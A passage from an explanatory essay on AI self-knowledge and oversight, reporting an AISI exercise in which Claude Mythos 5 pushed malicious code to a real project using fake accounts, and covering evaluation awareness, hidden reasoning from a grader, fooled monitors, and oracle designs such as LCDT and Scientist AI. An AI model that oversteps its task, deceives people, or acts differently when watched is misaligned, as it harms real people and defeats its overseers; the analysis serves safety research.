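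### An attack that the model itself called harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran that test, has since studied a more serious case. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

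Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But during the attack, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It could therefore have been honestly mistaken about its situation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). An agent on a long task periodically compresses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating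 the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. The model had the same information in both cases, so what it had been told could not explain a difference between its answers and its actions.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

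Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

These questions were about the target, so they did not test whether a model could predict its own next move. They do show a danger in relying on what a model says in an interview. An overseer who heard Mythos 5 correctly explain that the attack would hurt somebody might well have concluded that the model would not attack.

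Järviniemi and colleagues offer two compatible explanations, one of which is that Anthropic's training may have taught the model to give good answers to direct questions without having the same effect on its conduct in long, difficult tasks. They lacked the training details needed to test this.

Their other explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which a model's conclusions depend on whether they would allow it to finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was that an AI must be running the software project because it contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes seem blocked, so the designers must have intended this one. Every invalid argument they found favored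 the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

A strong initial belief that everything in a security exercise is staged could also make the errors one-sided, even if the task did not bias the model's reasoning. But Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it worked, although the evidence did not support this, which fits motivated reasoning somewhat better. Anthropic found a similar pattern in incidents during its own tests, where Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also identified recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

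Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The first condition for a useful self-report therefore has to be applied carefully, because a model may answer correctly when asked and still not use that knowledge while it acts.

Motivated reasoning can also defeat the third condition. Many overseers use a second AI system to read a model's written reasoning, in effect treating it as a continuous self-report. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of the incidents at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns more generally that several properties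 that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### When a model recognizes the test

To find out whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, two to five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not complete an attack:

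| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
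| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might try. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model reasoned for so long that it reached its memory limit in 153 of 200 runs.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognize that the exercise was a test of alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, so here too it did not always use what it could work out. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI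 disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

Their caution is justified. Suppose a model attacks in 30 percent of the runs in which it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10 percent of runs, testers measure an attack rate of 27 percent. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they measure 3 percent. The measured rate falls ninefold, even though both models would still attack in 30 percent of the runs in which they did not suspect a test.

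Evaluation awareness does not always make a model behave better. In the AISI experiments, models that suspected a test of their alignment generally did not attack. But a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may conclude that nobody can get hurt, and Mythos 5 often gave this as a justification for attacking. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate is hard to interpret. Such beliefs also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has said the situation is not real.

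Knowing how often a model recognizes that it is being tested is of limited use without measuring how that recognition affects its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states and scored how much recognition of a test had shaped each transcript. It had influenced a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether recognition had made those choices better or worse, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to reduce recognition and repeat the tests, either by making the scenarios more realistic or by altering the internal states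 that represent it.

### Warnings and evasion

The most general argument against giving a system better self-knowledge is that a system able to predict both its own behavior and how its overseers will judge it could use those predictions to evade oversight. If it expects a bad judgment, it can change its behavior whether or not it is being observed, which is what the overseers want. But it can also change its behavior only where they are looking, or keep behaving the same way and change what it reports.

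The argument assumes that the system can tell when and how its overseers are checking, and that something in its aims or training makes their judgment matter to it. The measurements of evaluation awareness support the first assumption. Some direct evidence for the second comes from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about concealing its actions from the system that graded it, and kept this reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the released model was greatly improved.

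Lindsey's experiments suggest that overseers could not fully avoid the problem by reading internal states. He asked models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and promising a reward had a similar effect to a direct instruction. Their control was incomplete, since they still represented the word more strongly than usual when told not to think about it.

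A model does not need much of a self-model to behave better during tests, though, because it only has to recognize that it is being tested. Self-prediction becomes important when a system has to anticipate which of its future actions would cause trouble, or keep a false account consistent with its later conduct. Blandfort and Pawar found current models poor at predicting their own rates of behavior, which presumably limits their ability to do these things and limits their ability to give useful warnings just as much.

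Those warnings are the main reply to the argument. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* mentions that introspection could make models more transparent and that it might help them deceive. An agent that knew it tended to start calling real people simulated after many failed attempts could warn its overseers beforehand, and they could disconnect it from the internet. They would not first have to reproduce the long series of failures in an outside test.

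Whether a system's self-knowledge helps or hinders oversight depends on how much the overseers could find out on their own. Suppose a system has a flaw that appears in 1 percent of runs, and the overseers can do only 50 test runs. If the system doesn't know about the flaw, the tests have about a 40 percent chance of revealing it. If the system does know, it could report the flaw, or it could keep quiet and avoid the flaw whenever it recognizes a test, in which case the overseers may never see it. In this example, self-knowledge helps the overseers only if the system is more than about 40 percent likely to report the flaw. With 500 test runs, they would find the flaw 99 percent of the time without any help, so they would gain very little from giving the system knowledge it might misuse.

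Overseers can estimate that chance by giving a model a known flaw and asking about it, as Betley and colleagues did. This measures the combined effect of the model's knowledge of the flaw and its willingness to disclose it, which is what overseers need for a decision. However, a model that recognizes the experiment may be more honest there than elsewhere, so the estimate is most reliable for models that seldom recognize when they are being tested. Mythos 5 was one of these, and it also attacked more often than any other model in AISI's exercises. Its failure to recognize the tests let the testers see what it would do but did not make it safer.

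## Designs with deliberately limited self-models

If a system can use knowledge of itself to evade its overseers, a designer might try to build one that lacks that knowledge. Most proposals of this kind concern oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. People act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle that understood this could use its answers to steer what people do. The designs below try to stop a system from knowing what effects its answers will have, or from using that knowledge, whereas the chicken rule stops a program from proving what it will do.

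### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a shaky bank is to fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the published figure is below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10 percent. If the figure is 50 percent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99 percent. Both 10 percent and 99 percent are therefore fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate if published.

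An oracle that aims for accuracy would choose the forecast that sets off a bank run. If its penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 10 percent has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A forecast of 99 percent has an expected penalty of only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, because the panic it causes makes a run 99 percent likely and the outcome is therefore easier to predict.

However, an oracle may not aim for the best score. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider one that learns from historical data, in which its own forecasts never affected the outcome. It could learn to report its honest probabilities or to report whatever earns the best expected score, and both would fit the data equally well. They think honest reporting is somewhat more likely, because maximizing the score takes extra calculation. But an honest oracle has no reason to prefer a forecast of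 10 percent to one of 99 percent, so whether the bank survives might depend on which fixed point the oracle finds first.

They also suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts will usually look good to their readers, since people avoid actions they expect to end badly. Bank runs are an exception, because each depositor who expects the others to withdraw is better off withdrawing too, although they would all prefer that nobody did.

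A designer could train the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for people, but that requires giving an AI the right goals, which is the problem oracles were meant to avoid. Rubi and Johannes prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own forecast. If the oracle treats the depositors' behavior as fixed, only one forecast is correct.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

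In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steve Byrnes proposes an oracle that lacks the belief "this system is me, and these are my outputs". It learns about the world by predicting missing pieces of recorded data, such as text and video. It may learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but it never concludes that it is that project, because nothing in its world model is marked as itself. A system that doesn't represent its own outputs can't plan to manipulate people with them or to keep itself switched on.

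Programmers would use the oracle by searching its model. For example, they could ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. If a university scientist combines two therapies in that scenario, people can then combine them in reality.

Once newspapers report the cure, the oracle reads about "the oracle in Mexico" and models it from the outside, like anything else. If it is then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it may answer that the scientists in Mexico will get a treatment from their oracle. That answer depends on what the system expects an oracle to say. The same problem could harm the bank if the system expected "the regulator's oracle" to forecast a run. Byrnes suggests asking instead about a cure found by people without access to any oracle.

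The design rules out reinforcement learning, because a system can't learn which of its actions worked without a record of which actions were its own. It also rules out acting in the world, so people have to carry out every plan. And since the oracle doesn't know that it is talking to anyone, it makes no effort to be understood. It might describe a successful cancer treatment without mentioning that a plague would follow. Byrnes suggests asking follow-up questions about side effects, which helps as long as people think of the right ones.

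A commenter objected that selection can produce self-serving behavior without self-awareness, as evolution does. Suppose 100 organizations each run an oracle, and half of the oracles happen to give answers that make people want to keep them. If the organizations shut down 10 percent of these and 50 percent of the others each year, about 36 of the first kind and 6 of the second remain after three years. Byrnes replied that engineers also copy the features of cameras they like, and nobody worries about it. He wants to prevent foresight, where a system works out in advance which answers will keep it running. That is a fair answer to the fear of scheming, but the regulator could still end up with an oracle that flatters it.

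### An oracle that believes its outputs change nothing

*Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) proposes an oracle that knows it exists and produces outputs, but is certain that those outputs affect neither the world it observes nor its own internal state. (Epiphenomenal means having no effects.) The oracle writes correct answers because it values having them on its output, not because it expects anyone to read them.

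This false belief is meant to stop the oracle from breaking out of its box, the restricted environment it runs in. Suppose it wants the result of a long calculation and accidentally takes over a network of computers, which do the calculation and send back the answer. An ordinary system might notice what it had done and do it again, but this one can't conclude that it caused anything. It would probably decide that a physical AI much like itself was responsible. It might even hope that the other AI breaks out, but it would not spend computing time on its own attempts, which it would consider futile.

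SilentCal does not expect the belief to make the answers safe. The oracle would choose its forecast together with the imagined twin, whose forecasts do affect people, and both would choose whichever forecast is most accurate after accounting for self-fulfilling effects. In the bank example, that forecast is 99 percent, so the design needs a separate mechanism to prevent the run.

The oracle also loses the ability to protect itself, which researchers call the anvil problem. An agent that doesn't regard its computer as part of the world can't work out that dropping an anvil on the computer would stop it from thinking, so it may eventually drop one. SilentCal accepts this risk because an oracle has few opportunities to harm itself and no strong reason to try. This argument is reasonable for a system that only writes answers, but much weaker for one with access to its own files.

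The false belief may not last, either. If the oracle ever built a component that tried things at random and repeated whatever worked, that component would learn which outputs have effects, whatever the rest of the system believed. A reader worried instead that an escaped system with a flawed understanding of the world could do unusual damage. SilentCal replied that the escape of a system with accurate beliefs would already be about as bad as possible.

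Claude Mythos 5 often justified its attacks on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated and nobody could get hurt. A system that was certain its outputs changed nothing would have the same justification for any output, which suggests a problem that could arise even without an escape.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, leave the oracle's beliefs alone and change its reward. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

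1. The oracle writes down its answer where nobody can see it.
2. With a small probability, say 1 percent, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the real outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only in an erasure, when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F under that condition. If depositors stay calm when the regulator publishes nothing, the oracle answers 10 percent, for an expected penalty of 0.09 in an erasure. Answering 99 percent would raise the penalty to (0.99 - 0.10)² + 0.09, or about 0.88. The answer of 10 percent also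 happens to remain true when the regulator publishes it.

The oracle may know that people will probably read its answer, but it can't gain anything from what they do next. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that does use a false belief. The erasure happens only in the model that the system uses for planning, so that model falsely represents the answer as one that nobody will see.

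The counterfactual oracle can't forecast what will happen once people know its forecast. This often doesn't matter. If it gives a dam a 40 percent chance of bursting, engineers can repair the dam so that the forecast no longer holds, which is what anyone asking about risks should want. But it can't predict how the public will respond to a warning that a health ministry is about to issue.

It also learns slowly, because only erasures provide feedback. If 1 percent of answers are erased, it needs about 50,000 questions to get feedback 500 times. The automatic system must also be able to score the answer without help from anyone who has read it. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer is erased.

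SilentCal points out that the reward controls which answer the oracle prefers but not how it finds that answer, so this oracle might still take over other computers to calculate a better one.

Self-fulfilling forecasts can also return if there is more than one oracle, even when each works as designed. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first may predict this and forecast a world where people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. If two regulators ask separate oracles about the bank, both fixed points return, because each oracle should forecast 99 percent if it predicts that the other will forecast 99 percent, and 10 percent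 if it predicts 10.

One could ask an oracle about a world with no oracles, but the people in that world would want to build one. Asking about a world where oracles are impossible avoids this problem, but that world may be too unlike the real one for the answer to be useful. Also, nobody knows how to train a system on questions that never get resolved. Rubi and Johannes suggest that the oracle could instead imagine a much simpler forecaster in its place, with a fixed set of probabilities.

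### An agent that believes it cannot influence anyone

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, proposes a rule for agents in general. LCDT, short for "lonely" causal decision theory, adds a step to causal decision theory, in which an agent traces the effects of each action through a diagram of causes. Before choosing, an LCDT agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its action to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then assumes that other agents and its later self respond to a fixed guess about what it will do, whatever it really does, so it no longer believes that its present action can change their decisions. It cuts the arrows only when it makes a decision, so it can still learn from an accurate model the rest of the time.

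These designs are meant to prevent deception, which works by changing other people's decisions. Suppose an agent goes through an inspected step and then an uninspected one, and can't tell which step it is at. Misbehaving earns 1 at the inspected step and 4 at the uninspected one, and ends the run. Behaving well earns nothing and lets the agent continue. An agent that always misbehaves earns 1. An agent that misbehaves with probability 5/8 at each step earns more, 5/8 + 3/8 × 5/8 × 4, or about 1.56 on average, because its good behavior serves as cover that sometimes gets it past the inspection.

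An LCDT agent sees no value in this cover, because it assumes that nothing it does can affect the inspector. It reasons that its choice makes no difference if it is at the inspected step, and that misbehaving helps it if it is at the other step. So it always misbehaves, and the inspector catches it at the first step, which reveals the agent's aims but doesn't improve them.

LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking has no effect. If its reward comes from a human judge, every action looks equally good to it. Its long-term plans depend on its fixed guess about what it will do later. It may start building a factory if it guesses that it will keep working on it, but not if it guesses that it will do nothing from now on. Shimi and Hubinger think LCDT is mainly useful for accurately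 simulating other agents, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

The guess can also make a forecast inaccurate. Suppose the bank oracle uses LCDT and guesses that it is equally likely to publish 10 percent or 99 percent. It assumes that depositors respond to this guess, so it expects the bank to fail with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.545. It publishes 54.5 percent, which starts a run, and the bank almost certainly fails even though the oracle did not intend to influence anyone.

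Shimi and Hubinger also point out that the agent has to know which parts of its model are agents. If it represents a person as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent, it cuts nothing and is free to deceive. Commenters found several other problems:

- The agent can leave a decision alone and change the result. For example, it could secretly swap the wires behind two buttons before a person presses one. A defender of LCDT replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap. The commenter agreed, but added that it would have no reason to reveal it either.
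- Its picture of the world can contradict itself. After burning someone's kite, it may be 99 percent sure that the kite is gone and 80 percent sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this, on the grounds that the contradiction appears only during decisions and does not affect what the agent learns.
- It might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later self will produce the same output whatever it does now.

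The last problem is a version of the anvil problem, and it seems the most serious for practical use. An agent that ignores its effects on other agents ignores the harm it does them, so it could injure people for a small gain. Shimi and Hubinger's simulators have fewer opportunities to do this, but only because their tasks are so limited.

### Whether a learned system would stay ignorant

A programmer can leave an arrow out of a hand-drawn diagram, but a neural network develops its own representations during training. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* objected that nobody knows how to keep a concept of self out of those representations, or how to predict whether one will form. Byrnes conceded part of this. He later withdrew his claim that any program that takes an input and computes a fixed answer is self-unaware. He also withdrew an example of an idealized machine that searches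 for the best predictor of all the data on the internet, since that predictor might itself be self-aware.

Byrnes suggested labeling some of a program's variables as facts about the world and others as facts about the program, and keeping the two separate. This might work for software that people write line by line, but a trained network doesn't come with labeled variables. Another commenter argued that the separation can't be complete, because every program runs on a physical machine. The commenter recalled a program that won a contest by allocating so much memory that its competitors on the same computer ran out, although it had no information about them.

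Rubi and Johannes consider two ways to make a network ignorant of itself. Researchers could find and delete the network's concept of itself, which would take much better tools for reading internal states. Or they could remove text about AI from the training data, but a capable system might still infer the missing information from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay gave the example of an advertising company that had removed enough personal details from its customer data to meet the legal standard, but could still narrow each record down to about three people.

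Neither essay tests its arguments and anecdotes on a model, but Betley and colleagues ran a relevant experiment. After training on risky choices, their models described themselves as risk-taking, although the training examples never mentioned the habit. Deleting descriptions of a system therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to describe itself, at least when its own behavior is in the training data. However, those models had previously been trained on a lot of text about AI, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained without such text would learn about itself.

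Researchers at LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, found that language models can detect disturbances to their own activations, which gives them a source of information other than text. While a model read a passage, the researchers set some of its activations to zero or added random noise during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes zero out activations during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used. The experiment does not show that models use such a signal without being asked about it.

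Keeping a system ignorant of AI, if it worked, should prevent evaluation awareness, but it would also make the system worse at some of the work people most want from it. Rubi and Johannes note that a model that reasons about a world without AI could not give good advice on how to delay the development of dangerous AI. A system that knew nothing about AI would also be of little use for monitoring other AI systems.

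### Scientist AI

Monitoring other AI systems is one of the main uses that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, have in mind for Scientist AI. This is a proposed system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals in the world. The 2025 proposal limits what the system can use about itself in three ways:

- It has no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer and it can't build up a picture of its situation.
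- Questions avoid mentioning the system. It might still infer something about its situation from the wording.
- A question can stipulate that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The system then gives probabilities for that imaginary world, much like a counterfactual oracle.

The third method can run into the division by zero that Emmy faced. If the system's data make it certain that people will read the answer, a question that assumes they won't is conditioned on an event with probability zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent inside the system could use this freedom to choose answers for their effects. They suggest having a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

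In the next version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system no longer needs to ignore its influence. The Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, must model the effects of publishing its own forecasts. For each figure the system might publish, such as 10 or 99 percent, the Predictor estimates how likely the bank would then be to fail. Separate code looks for fixed points, which are figures that remain accurate after publication. If both 10 and 99 are fixed points, the code chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. If there are no fixed points, it can publish the figure closest to the probability that would result from publishing it.

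The code can also withhold the forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. If the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing without any forecast, the odds of failure are 1 to 9. Publishing a forecast of 99 percent would raise them to 99 to 1, or 891 times as high, while publishing a forecast of 10 percent would leave them unchanged.

This version relies on how the Predictor learns rather than on what it doesn't know. Training fits the Predictor to a fixed dataset and never rewards it for the effects of its published answers. Any records of those effects can enter only the data for a new training run. The data also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor treats human goals and opinions as facts to explain rather than adopting them. Bengio and colleagues call the result "disinterested". The Predictor could know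 exactly how a 99 percent forecast would affect the bank, but nothing in its training would have favored that outcome.

This is a better response to the bank run than ignorance, because the people responsible for the choice can see that there is one. Designers have to answer the hard question of which outcome is better when they write the rule. They may get it wrong, but their answer is written down where they can read it.

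It remains possible that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous Predictor as one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit, despite the check on what the system publishes. They prove a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training makes dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

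The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor checking the replies of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 people, each over 100 important replies. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If each error had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of -20,000.

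Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, which matters because one shared flaw could produce all of them. If 1 percent of Predictors failed to recognize slow psychological harm of any kind, about 1 percent would misjudge all 10,000 replies. Bengio and colleagues expect training to correct such widespread errors, which is plausible if the data contain enough examples of the harm, but they can't calculate C or R for a real system.

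The argument also covers only a single Predictor, not several interacting ones, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of the two regulators. It doesn't cover agents that other developers might build on top of a Predictor, or people who misuse an honest one.

### What researchers have built and tested

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earned between 0 and 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When investors saw it, a company earned 70 percent of its usual profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

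The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong, by up to 7.5 for the most profitable company. For the company that usually earns 6, the forecast that would come true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network kept forecasting 6. The design is meant to work this way, and the experiment clearly shows how much accuracy it loses. The experiment is a weak test of safety, because a network this simple had no model of investors and could not have tried to manipulate them.

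The self-unaware oracle, the epiphenomenal oracle and LCDT are proposals in online essays. Shimi and Hubinger worked through LCDT's choices in small decision problems on paper, but the essays report no trained system based on any of the three proposals.

Scientist AI has a much more detailed theory, but Bengio and colleagues test none of it in the 2026 paper. They specify what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

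One property the design needs is consistency. Suppose the Predictor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the bank is hiding bad loans, and that the bank has a 34 percent chance of failing if it is and a 4 percent chance if it isn't. Its overall forecast should then be 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 10 percent, whether it answers directly or reasons through the two possibilities. The training objective penalizes any difference between the two answers. Ordinary language models can't be relied on for this. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the models' probabilities break even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 100 percent.

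Bengio and colleagues also describe how to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by their scores, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim. The search could miss dangerous Predictors, so finding none would not prove it.
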